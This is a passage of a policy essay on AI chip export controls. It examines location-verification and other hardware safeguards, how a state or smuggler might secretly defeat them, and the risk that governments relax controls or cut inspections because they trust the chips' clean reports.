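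Reported crime near the new cameras nevertheless fell by 19% relative to the average, with property crime down 17% and violent crime down 26%. The researchers found no clear sign that crime had moved to nearby streets, though they caution that such shifts are hard to detect. Arrests also fell, by 11%, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Video Surveillance Cameras in Medellín*, which summarises the version of the study published in 2021. More arrests therefore can't explain the drop in crime, and the cameras most likely deterred offenders.

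These cameras were real, and an offender could never be sure that nobody was watching. Gómez and colleagues list evaluations from other cities that found crime fell by 18% to 57%, and others that found it rose by up to 24%. In Stockholm's subway, cameras cut crime by 25% at city-centre stations, but most of the property crime moved outside, much as chip smugglers might switch to older models.

Deterrence can also wear off. Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2015) quote a San Francisco police inspector who thought the city's cameras deterred no one, because offenders had noticed that "there's no immediate consequence to the behavior". In Medellín the effect grew during the study, but the average site had been under a camera for only ten months. Real enforcement also seems to add to the effect. Gómez and colleagues cite an experiment in Newark, New Jersey, in which researchers randomly assigned extra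 operators to some cameras, and violent crime and disorder fell significantly at those sites.

Tax authorities also rely on fear of detection. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) worked with one to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. In the standard economic model, firms weigh the gain from evasion against the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Information about audits did reduce evasion, but it seems to have worked more by frightening firms than by improving this calculation. If smugglers react the same way, a location check could deter them more than its real chance of catching them would justify.

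#### Smugglers and states

This evidence probably applies reasonably well to small smugglers, who, like thieves and small firms, have few ways to learn their true chance of getting caught. Even for them, nobody can reliably estimate the size of the deterrent effect. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report on chip tracking. Feldgoise expects location checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but calls the exact amount "unknowable".

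The evidence applies much less to a state. A state can buy the same chips, take them apart and practise an attack on disconnected machines, where a failed attempt sets off no alarm. Until it has a method it trusts, it may hold back just as a smuggler would. After that, the mechanism no longer deters it, and only the fear of being exposed by some other source remains.

Residual deterrence therefore does little to strengthen the case for a mechanism when the harm comes mainly from a state. The break-even probability was 20% in the earlier example, where the harm from misplaced reliance was eight times the government's gain from relaxing. It would rise only to 22% if a broken mechanism kept all of its ordinary value against smugglers.

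### Why a break can stay hidden

When a rival defeats a verification mechanism, the government gets the clean report it was hoping for, so it has no reason to complain. The owner of a copied bank card, by contrast, eventually notices the missing money.

Tee and Happel warn that an attacker with physical access to a chip could extract the key that ping-based location checks depend on. Suppose a buyer in Malaysia copies a chip's key into another device and ships the chip to China. The device in Malaysia can answer each challenge on time with a valid signature. Nothing in the reply would show that it came from the wrong machine, which is why Tee and Happel want to identify chips by their physical quirks instead of by keys.

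Large organisations have managed this sort of deception before. Volkswagen modified its cars to cheat emissions tests, and Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of employees took part.

Enforcement statistics may not reveal a break either, because they include only the cheating that somebody detected. Feldgoise compares chip smuggling to an iceberg and says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of it is below the surface. If the authorities know of 100 diverted shipments, the true total is 200 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. If smuggling doubled from 200 shipments to 400 while the share detected fell from 50% to 10%, known cases would drop from 100 to 40, and officials could easily mistake this for a 60% improvement.

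### What could expose it

A break can come to light when someone who knows about it talks. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats on domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees, because of the risk of whistleblowers. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of revealing the secret in any year, five people will keep it for about 20 years on average, and 50 people for about two and a half. A state can punish whistleblowers more severely than a company can, which presumably makes them rarer.

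Physical examination could also reveal compromised devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose thoroughly testing a random sample of perhaps one in 1,000 finished devices, including detailed imaging of the chip. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices at the factory, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, compared with about 10% if they had compromised 100. An attacker would need many chips to train a forbidden model, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model might take just one.

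Inspecting a sample of chips at the factory also can't reveal anything an owner does later. To detect later tampering, Aarne and Petrie suggest random on-site inspections and a registry of who holds each chip. Devices could also log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain those gaps, since they might have used the time to tamper with the device. If police seized a chip in a forbidden country and its latest report had placed it somewhere else, that would be even stronger evidence that the mechanism was broken.

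Governments already have some sources of this kind. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers were likely to divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). If the tracker and the chip gave different locations, investigators would know that something was wrong. Feldgoise says that indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten chip-smuggling schemes.

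Paper records can also help. In *Covert Compute*, a report from the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach users in China. These records don't come from the chips, so a buyer who forged a chip's location report wouldn't change them. Records are less useful against a state that keeps chips in a secret facility, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government might pressure companies into falsifying their books.

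Independent researchers may find the flaw without catching anyone cheating. Aarne and Petrie propose giving them randomly chosen devices to attack. A successful attack would show that a rival could have defeated the mechanism, though not whether one had. That may be enough for a government deciding how far to trust clean reports.

### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

In a recent real case from cryptography, a few parties knew of a weakness in something many others relied on. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The British agency had learned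 of it from the Americans through classified channels.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave more detail in a joint statement on December 5. In recent months, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and neither they nor the two governments have named the algorithms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the weaknesses are relevant to AI chips.

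Before December, a handful of people knew that some widely used cryptography was weak, while everyone else went on trusting it. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". That implies a capable state might be able to exploit it. The important difference from a broken treaty mechanism is that the people who found these weaknesses reported them, whereas a rival's laboratory would have had good reason to keep them secret.

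The case also suggests that such secrets may not last as long as they used to. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, so others may too, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. AI had already found flaws in other cryptography that summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, and the company published both. If AI makes flaws easier to find, fewer will stay undiscovered. The number of secret breaks could then rise or fall, depending on who finds the flaws first and whether they tell anyone.

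Discovering the flaw also doesn't fix it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer standards based on different mathematics by the first half of 2027. Replacing flawed chips would take longer, at least 3.7 years by Petrie and Aarne's estimate. During those years the government would at least know not to rely on the chips' clean reports.

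## Relaxing export controls because chips carry safeguards

A government that learns a verification mechanism has been broken can stop trusting new reports, but it can't get back the chips it has already allowed to be exported. This matters most in export policy, where governments are tempted to allow more chip sales, or sales to more countries, because the chips carry a safeguard.

Relaxing export controls because chips carry safeguards does harm only if a manufacturer fits a safeguard to its chips, a government eases its controls because of it, somebody secretly defeats it, and chips then reach a forbidden user who would not have got them under the old rules. Manufacturers are already fitting safeguards, smugglers are already diverting chips, and the record of commercial attestation makes a secret break quite plausible. It is doubtful that a government would ease controls for this reason.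 Several people have proposed it, but the United States has so far eased its chip controls mainly for other reasons, and in November 2026 it tightened them.

### Proposals to trade safeguards for access

To keep AI chips out of China, a government also has to restrict sales to any country that smugglers might use as a route. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga describes how US restrictions spread from China and a few other countries in 2022 to all but 18 countries in 2025. He argues that these restrictions cost American firms sales and push foreign buyers towards other suppliers. If chips could show where they were, the government could loosen the restrictions on honest buyers.

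The idea of exempting equipped chips from export controls goes back at least to 2024, when Kulp and colleagues explored it in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND. Burga later proposed changing a licence exception that let a firm in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100s a year, worth $42.5 million, without a licence. The exception set no limit for the country as a whole, and a smuggler could set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars. Burga would cut the limit to 200 chips in places where diversion was a concern, including Malaysia and Singapore, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate.

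To earn the certificate, a chip would need a way to show that it had not moved to a forbidden country, or a feature that made it much less useful for forbidden purposes. It would also have to resist or reveal tampering. Burga's draft would let chips qualify through location checks 60 days after publication, but through features that make them less useful for forbidden purposes only after ten months. The first certificates would therefore probably have gone to chips with location checks, which are among the easier mechanisms to attack.

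Burga considers the plan low-risk even if the safeguards fail, because the limit would then be no looser than before. That is correct relative to the old limit, but the plan would then be looser than a limit of 200 for everybody. A smuggler with 59 shell companies could import about 100,000 chips a year under a limit of 1,700, but only 11,800 under a limit of 200. If he could defeat the certified safeguard, he could use the exception for certified chips to import the other 88,500. The plan therefore creates reliance harm only if the government could have lowered the limit without offering the exception. The exception may well have been necessary to get any reduction at all, in which case Burga is right.

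A smaller part of the plan requires more trust in location reports. Burga suggests revising the list of restricted countries as the reports reveal where most diversion happens. Smugglers who could forge reports would make their country appear free of diversion. If that country then came off the list, the higher limit would apply there even to chips with no safeguard.

Burga describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as "chronically underfunded and understaffed", so he would make chip firms prove that their mechanisms work, with other agencies helping the bureau to assess the evidence. The firms know the hardware best, but they would also have a strong reason to present their test results as favorably as possible, because a certificate would let them sell each customer up to 1,500 more chips a year, worth about $37.5 million. The bureau could revoke a certificate if a mechanism proved inadequate,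 and exporters would have to report any evidence of tampering immediately.

Burga would not sell chips with safeguards to China or Russia, because a determined state might bypass any such mechanism. He would relax controls only for allies and neutral countries. This would stop China and Russia from buying the chips directly, but a front company in a neutral country could still buy them and bypass the safeguards using a method that either state's laboratories had developed.

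Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple make a broader case in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), where Burga also works. They want to build flexHEG-style hardware into AI chips, which they think would make it "feasible to export AI chips broadly" while controlling how people use them. They compare the AI market to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers were wary because they could not tell how worn a car was. Trade grew once sellers could prove a car's mileage. The comparison also applies to broken mechanisms, because a buyer who trusts a rolled-back odometer will pay more for a worn-out car than a buyer who has no odometer and assumes the worst.

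Ammann and Dalrymple take this risk seriously and want secure updates that can repair flaws found later. They think about $30 million over three years could advance the technology far enough for industry to take over. The exports they have in mind would depend on hardware that nobody sells yet. A government under pressure from chip companies might be tempted to grant the same access in return for today's location software.

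### What the United States has done so far

American regulators have relaxed an export control in return for a technical safeguard before. In 2016 the bureau exempted sensitive data from the normal export restrictions if its owner encrypted it to a high standard. Burga considers this a success because the rules for military data later adopted a similar exemption and all the major US cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard. The exemption is also an example of a reliance effect, because anyone who could secretly break the encryption could read data that the older restrictions would have kept in the country. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 may or may not put the exemption at risk.

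The nearest equivalent for AI chips was a condition of the bureau's special status for trusted data-centre operators. Applicants had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the intended country, and the bureau explicitly accepted delay-based location checks as a possible method. The status was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework from January 2025. The bargain was barely tested, because in May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce the framework, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

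#### H200 sales to China

The most prominent easing since then did not depend on chip safeguards. Until January 2026, officials by default refused applications to sell Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now consider each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions. The bureau justified the change by the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

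Several of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders in the United States, and for each chip model, it can send China and Macau no more than half the computing power it has shipped to US customers. The buyer must describe its physical security and screen its own customers so that military users can't rent the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves, though it may test only a sample of the chips.

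None of these conditions requires a chip to report its location or limit its own use. The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared, but this does not show where they go next. The bureau decides case by case, so it could attach a hardware condition to a particular licence, but the general rule does not require one.

Officials did not rely on a location check for these H200s, so a broken check will not be the cause if some of the chips end up with the Chinese military. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, the cap would have permitted up to 500,000 for China. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although it still earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips.

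The H200 rule shows that officials will ease a control based on fairly weak assurances. They accepted a buyer's account of its own screening procedures. A signed location report looks like much better evidence, so a company offering one might easily persuade them.

#### The November 2026 rule

Ten months later the bureau moved in the other direction. It issued an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the public can still comment, and the new restrictions have applied since November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains the main aim, which is to stop buyers from avoiding the limits on physical shipments by renting computing power in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

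Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing power, or about 760 H100s. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying companies based in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau added these five countries because of the risk of diversion.

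The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. This relaxed controls only on paper, because the government had stopped enforcing the framework 18 months earlier, and there is no sign that it stopped because of chip tracking. For a buyer in Malaysia, the practical effect was a new licence requirement.

#### Nvidia makes tracking compulsory for some customers

On November 30, eleven days after the rule took effect, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The companies will use it to show the bureau's auditors where their chips are. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

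The announcement gave no start date, and CSET says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China. A 20-mile error would matter more for a buyer near a border, or for distinguishing two warehouses in the same city.

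Nvidia has not announced any reduction in its other precautions, and says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. If the report is right, companies that want the status would be accepting tracking in return for a commercial privilege, much as a country might accept it in return for easier licences.

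The US government tightened its export controls even as chip tracking spread, which is evidence against the fear that tracking is already causing governments to relax them.

The November rule may nevertheless make a future bargain more likely, because Malaysian buyers now need a licence they didn't need before, and its approval can be sped up. An official has to decide what evidence to accept. A buyer whose chips have all reported their location as Kuala Lumpur for a year has an obvious argument for quick approval, and the official has little other evidence. Any easing would probably come first in individual licensing decisions like this one, which are less visible than a change in the rules.

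Legislators could also rely on chip safeguards by not passing a restriction they would otherwise have passed. Suppose they are considering a ban on chip sales to a country with a smuggling problem, and accept compulsory tracking instead. They have not relaxed any existing control, but sales continue because they trust the tracking. This reliance would be hard to find in the public record, since legislators rarely have to explain why they did not pass a law.

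### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of safeguard compulsory. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report that Senator Banks' office circulated in July, said the Chip Security Act would go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. It would be joined by the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales, and the MATCH Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed to attach all three. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so its details could differ from earlier versions.

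*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within one year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported. The mechanism would have to make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to reliably verify whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip.

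The term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, as well as "periodic on-site audits" at the buyer's premises. The department would choose among these. Newsroom America describes the options as inspections, statements by companies and ping-based signals, of which pings are the most demanding. The law could therefore take effect without adding any new on-chip mechanism that could be broken.

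Rehman points out that periodic inspections are not necessarily random, and a buyer who knows when the inspectors are coming can move anything incriminating beforehand. Predictable inspections could produce clean reports for years while diversion continued, just as a forged location signal could.

Industry has objected on different grounds. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Foster says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could of course do it, though they put nothing in writing. Both sides were discussing whether the mechanism could work at all, but a location check can work in ordinary use and still fail against somebody who has extracted a chip's key.

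#### Whether the Act eases anything

The Act's main provision adds a requirement for exporters without offering them easier licences in return. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted a version in June that also calls for a report on the export of products "if the products include chip security mechanisms". Officials could use such a report to recommend easier terms for chips with these mechanisms, but a recommendation would not change any rule by itself.

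At least one prominent supporter of tracking, Senator Elizabeth Warren, seems to regard it as an addition to export controls. She backs all three bills and told a hearing that any exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". In the same remarks, she called for sending no chips to China at all. She may be too confident about how much a tag can reveal, but she is not proposing tags as a substitute for a ban.

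The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, while the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to one year to require safeguards. If both periods begin at enactment and the department uses its full year, exporters will have about six months of reports from the new mechanisms when the 18 months end. Companies that want the ban to lapse could cite those reports if they are clean. But the reports would cover chips sold elsewhere, so they would be very weak evidence of how well the mechanism would hold up in China, where a state could take its time attacking it.

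#### Why a forgery triggers nothing

The Act also includes a duty to report problems, and Burga's draft rule has a similar one. Such duties depend on somebody noticing a problem. If a chip stops responding, or responds too slowly to be where its owner says it is, the mechanism fails to confirm the location and the exporter has something to report. But if the owner has forged the response, the mechanism confirms the claimed location, so the exporter sees nothing unusual and has no duty to report.

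Reporting duties therefore work well against clumsy cheats and owners who unplug their chips, but not against a successful forgery.

### How a defeat leads to diversion

Burga thinks smugglers would find it very difficult to "spoof" chips at scale, which means making chips in China appear to be somewhere else. He considers taking a chip offline fairly easy, but doing so raises an alarm.

How difficult an attack is depends on whether its cost rises with the number of chips, and Burga's draft suggests requiring that it does. By Burga's figures, an H100 costs about $25,000. If a smuggler has to spend $5,000 in a laboratory on each chip, the attack adds 20% to the cost of the chip, and some smugglers will give up. If a state spends $10 million once to develop a method that works on every chip, and uses it on 100,000 of them, the attack costs $100 a chip, or 0.4% of the price. Copying each chip's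 key would resemble the first case, and exploiting a flaw in software that all the chips share would resemble the second.

A defeated safeguard leads to more diversion only if somebody wants the chips and can move them, and there is little doubt about either. Faisal reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at the December 3 hearing that smugglers are taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Smugglers reportedly moved more than 450,000 chips there in 2024 and 2025, though this figure is best treated as a rough guide because, in CSET's view, nobody knows the true volume.

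Smugglers diverted these chips while controls were in place and hardly any chips reported their location. They did not need a broken safeguard, so it would be wrong to attribute all future diversion to trusting one. Only the diversion under eased rules beyond what would have happened under the current rules should count.

### How many chips could be at stake

Suppose that American firms export one million chips equipped with the safeguard in a year under relaxed rules. Suppose also that smugglers who can defeat the safeguard divert 10% of them, or 100,000 chips, but would have diverted only 1%, or 10,000, if it had worked.

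How much of this the easing caused depends on what would have happened under the old rules with no safeguard. The table gives four possibilities, with made-up figures. The last column shows how likely a secret break would have to be before easing the rules increased the expected number of diverted chips.

| Under the old rules | Chips exported | Share diverted | Chips diverted | Extra diversion if rules are eased and the safeguard is broken | Easing increases expected diversion if the chance of a break is above |
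|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials refuse most buyers and check the rest closely | 200,000 | 5% | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0% |
| Officials approve half as many chips | 500,000 | 10% | 50,000 | 50,000 | 44% |
| Officials refuse most buyers, who turn to smugglers | 200,000 | 40% | 80,000 | 20,000 | 78% |
| Officials approve the same exports anyway | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 0 | Never |

The last column is calculated from *b*, the chance of a secret break. Expected diversion under eased rules is 10,000 + 90,000*b* chips. If officials would otherwise have approved half as many chips, smugglers would have diverted 50,000. The two amounts are equal when *b* is 40,000/90,000, or about 44%.

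A government has the most to lose by trusting a safeguard when its existing export controls are effective, because any chance that the safeguard is broken then makes diversion worse. If strict controls have mainly created customers for smugglers, combining a moderately reliable safeguard with looser rules could reduce diversion, which is roughly what supporters of conditional controls hope for. If officials would have approved the exports anyway, as they were prepared to do for H200s without an on-chip safeguard, a broken safeguard does no extra harm.

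We can't tell from public evidence which of these is closest to the truth. For a country like Malaysia, which now needs licences but remains an important market, approving half as many chips seems a reasonable middle case. That gives about 50,000 extra diverted chips per million exported, with a range of zero to 90,000.

In the same middle case, an extra 500,000 exports at $25,000 each would bring in $12.5 billion. If the safeguard turned out to be broken, each of the 50,000 extra diverted chips would have to do $250,000 of harm, ten times its price, to cancel out that revenue. The true break-even harm is lower, because making the chips costs money and the firms might have sold some of them elsewhere, so revenue overstates the benefit to the country. Still, an official can compare this figure with the harm a diverted chip is likely to do. A chip that ends up in a small company's recommendation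 system surely does less harm than that, while one in a military programme might do far more.

The harm also depends on whether the chips end up in one place. Training a frontier system typically takes 100,000 chips or more, so 50,000 together would be a large share of what is needed. They would be much less useful for training if they were scattered among hundreds of buyers, though the buyers could still run existing models on them. A state that had organised the diversion through its own front companies could bring the chips together, but smugglers selling to the highest bidder probably would not.

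### Delivered chips cannot be recalled

If the bureau discovers that a safeguard is broken, it can revoke the certificate, restore the licence requirement and refuse the next shipment, but these steps don't affect chips that have already been exported. In the middle case, a break that stays hidden for three years means 150,000 extra diverted chips.

The November rule shows how little direct power a government has over hardware abroad. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Because the threat concerns future purchases, it may be effective against a cloud company that has to keep buying new chips, but it has little effect on a shell company that has already delivered its goods and closed.

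A licensing mechanism would give the government more control, because officials could refuse to renew the licences of diverted chips. This would help if the smuggler had forged only the chips' location and the licensing system still worked. If the same attack had also defeated the licensing system, the government would find out when it refused to renew the licences and the chips kept working.

The harm from a diverted chip shrinks somewhat over time, because the chip loses value as better ones appear. The H200 is already a generation behind Blackwell. A loss that would be serious in the first year may be tolerable by the fifth. But if AI capabilities depend heavily on who has the most computing power over the next few years, the chips matter most in that early period.

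Because the mistake is hard to undo, a government has good reason to ease its rules in stages. It might allow 100,000 extra exports in the first year and wait for evidence before permitting more. If a secret break led to the loss of 10% of those chips, the government would lose track of 10,000. This approach works well against smugglers, who want money quickly and would probably start cheating immediately. But a patient state could comply throughout the trial and exploit the break only after the government raised the limit. A successful trial is therefore better evidence about smugglers than about states, and it justifies less easing than it might seem to.

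### Tracking without easing any rule

Supporters of location checks can reply that these arguments don't count against tracking itself, because a government could require the checks, keep all its existing export controls and use the results only as leads for investigators. In the middle case, with the old rules and 500,000 chips exported, 50,000 chips would be diverted with either no safeguard or a secretly broken one, compared with 5,000 with a working one.

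Burga's case for location checks is mostly of this kind. A chip going offline doesn't prove that it is in China, but investigators can no longer confirm that it is elsewhere. If 500 chips at one address stopped reporting in the same week, investigators would know where to go first, whereas at present they have few ways to choose among thousands of buyers. Even smugglers who knew how to forge a report might make mistakes, and each mistake would give investigators a new lead.

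This is a strong reply, and a good reason to install location checks without waiting for one that nobody can defeat. But it requires the government to keep its other precautions after the leads begin to arrive. Burga suggests that the bureau could concentrate on silent chips while "not worrying about chips that continue to provide consistent location data". That is a sensible use of time for a small agency with too few investigators, as long as the data is true. If a rival can forge the data, the chips that report most consistently may include the ones it has diverted, and the agency would not investigate them.

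## Cutting back inspections and intelligence collection

When an agency stops investigating chips with clean reports, it gives up a precaution, even if it keeps the same rules and inspectors. Companies notice when a government relaxes its export controls, but outsiders rarely learn where inspectors went last year or which countries an intelligence service has stopped watching closely. Inspections and intelligence collection are also the government's best chance of discovering that the mechanism has been secretly broken, so if it cuts them, it misses more cheating and the break lasts longer.

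### Replacing inspectors or directing them

An agency can use a chip mechanism as a substitute for human checks or as a complement that makes them more valuable, for example by showing inspectors where to look. Supporters of location checks usually have a complement in mind. Tim Fist of IFP told Reuters that the bureau "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once they are overseas. Location checks would at least separate the chips that smugglers have very likely not touched from the rest. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* comes closer to describing a substitute when it asks why anyone should "send people to safeguard the supply chain" if technology can already do it better.

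A warning from the mechanism makes visiting a site more worthwhile, while a clean report makes it seem less so. The total number of visits may rise or fall, but visits to sites with clean reports will almost certainly fall, and those are the only visits that can catch someone forging clean reports.

Suppose the bureau makes 200 visits a year to sites that hold exported AI chips. Suppose also that the owners of 2% of the sites with clean reports are forging those reports, and that any inspector who visited would notice.

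| Visits a year to sites with clean reports | Chance of finding a forger within a year | Average time until inspectors find one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 3 months |
| 20 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 0 | 0% | Never |

The bureau makes 200 visits in every row. In the lower two, it spends most or all of them on sites the mechanism has flagged. It probably catches more smugglers there than it used to, so its annual results improve. But if the forgers divert 50,000 chips a year, they divert about 112,000 more when the bureau takes 2.5 years instead of three months to find the first of them.

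### American inspections in 2026

The bureau's visits are called end-use checks. An American official visits the foreign buyer's premises, tries to confirm that the goods are there and in proper use, and recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 after the goods had shipped. Export control officers stationed at embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks.

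Those checks cover every kind of controlled export, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment, so only some concern AI chips. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examines controls on Russia and Belarus, says that officers check less than 1% of the items exported each year. The bureau objects that most American exports, such as farm goods, are outside its jurisdiction or pose no threat to security. This is a fair point, and officers may check a considerably higher share of AI chip shipments.

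So far, the number of inspectors has grown. The bureau had 11 export control officers abroad in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when it averaged 1,494 checks a year. By June 2025 it had 12 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the number from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. The full request is for $450 million, up from $235 million the year before.

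Congress may not fund all of this, but the bureau is asking for more people while Nvidia is extending its tracking tool. If officials already regarded tracking as a replacement for inspectors, they would hardly be trying to more than double the number of officers abroad.

The growth does not show where the new officers will go. Specialists in Washington have to choose which shipments to check before the officers can visit anyone, and the inspector general found that the specialists chose them largely by searching millions of records by hand. One specialist looked at transactions from the past 12 months and another went back five years. A senior official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". Specialists working this way would have good reason to welcome a list of chips that had failed a location check, and would have little time left for chips that had passed.

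### Laws, careers and budgets

Legal wording can lead exporters to replace audits with location checks instead of using both. If a rule accepts any one of several methods, as a rule under the Chip Security Act could, an exporter that has paid for location checks has no legal reason to pay for audits as well. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that location verification "would likely be the primary monitoring technique" under the Act. GeoComply sells location technology and has an interest in this outcome, but the prediction is plausible because site visits are expensive. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends on-site inspections only for high-risk exports because of the labour and cost involved.

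Such a rule would mainly reduce the audits that companies pay for. The bureau's own officers could still visit anyone they chose, but their choices depend partly on what helps their careers. If a site later turns out to be empty, an official who ignored a warning about it will have to explain why, while one who skipped it after a year of signed, clean reports can cite those reports. The reports would also be better documentation than the bureau has for many of its own checks. Its main system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence for 111 of the 157 checks that the auditors reviewed.

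Budget pressure also favours cutting inspections. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is a good argument for hiring them, but an agency that justifies its staff by the fines they bring in will find it hard to defend visiting an apparently honest buyer, because such a visit usually produces a favourable rating and no revenue.

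Budgets will also shrink at some point, and officials will have to decide what to cut. There will be a strong case for keeping location checks, because the most thorough comparison so far favours them.

### CSET's comparison of pings and visits

For the September 2026 report, CSET researchers examined five types of methods for locating a chip: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based checks. The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

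Feldgoise told Tavenner in October that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Video is difficult to secure because, as IAPS points out, an owner could stage an inspection or use AI to create a false feed.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that had qualified. For each scenario, they modelled each method's cost and the expected number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario.

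Once the landmark servers are running, checking one more chip costs very little, whereas every visit requires travel and an officer's time. CSET adds that the advantage of pings grows as more chips are deployed. An official with a fixed budget might reasonably conclude that money spent on visits would do more good if spent on pings.

A ping network can detect more diverted chips per dollar than inspection visits do, even if moving the visits' budget to the network would reduce the total detected. Suppose the network costs $2 million a year and detects 1,000 diverted chips, while $8 million of visits detects 400 others. The network detects 500 chips per million dollars and the visits detect 50. But the network already checks every chip that can answer, so spending the other $8 million on it would detect very few more, and the agency would no longer detect the 400 that the visits find.

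The figures also assume that the mechanism works. If a state has learned to forge its replies, the network finds none of that state's diverted chips, however much is spent on it. This possibility has little effect on a comparison of expected detections. In the example, pings would still find more per dollar unless the chance of a complete break was above 90%. Pings could therefore be much better value for money and still be a bad choice to rely on alone.

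Even working pings cannot detect some violations. According to Voltgrid News, which relays CSET's findings, a location check can't show who is using a chip. A data centre in Malaysia could report its position truthfully while renting its computing power to a Chinese company, which the November rule restricts. To find that out, the bureau would need customer records, an informant or somebody asking questions on site.

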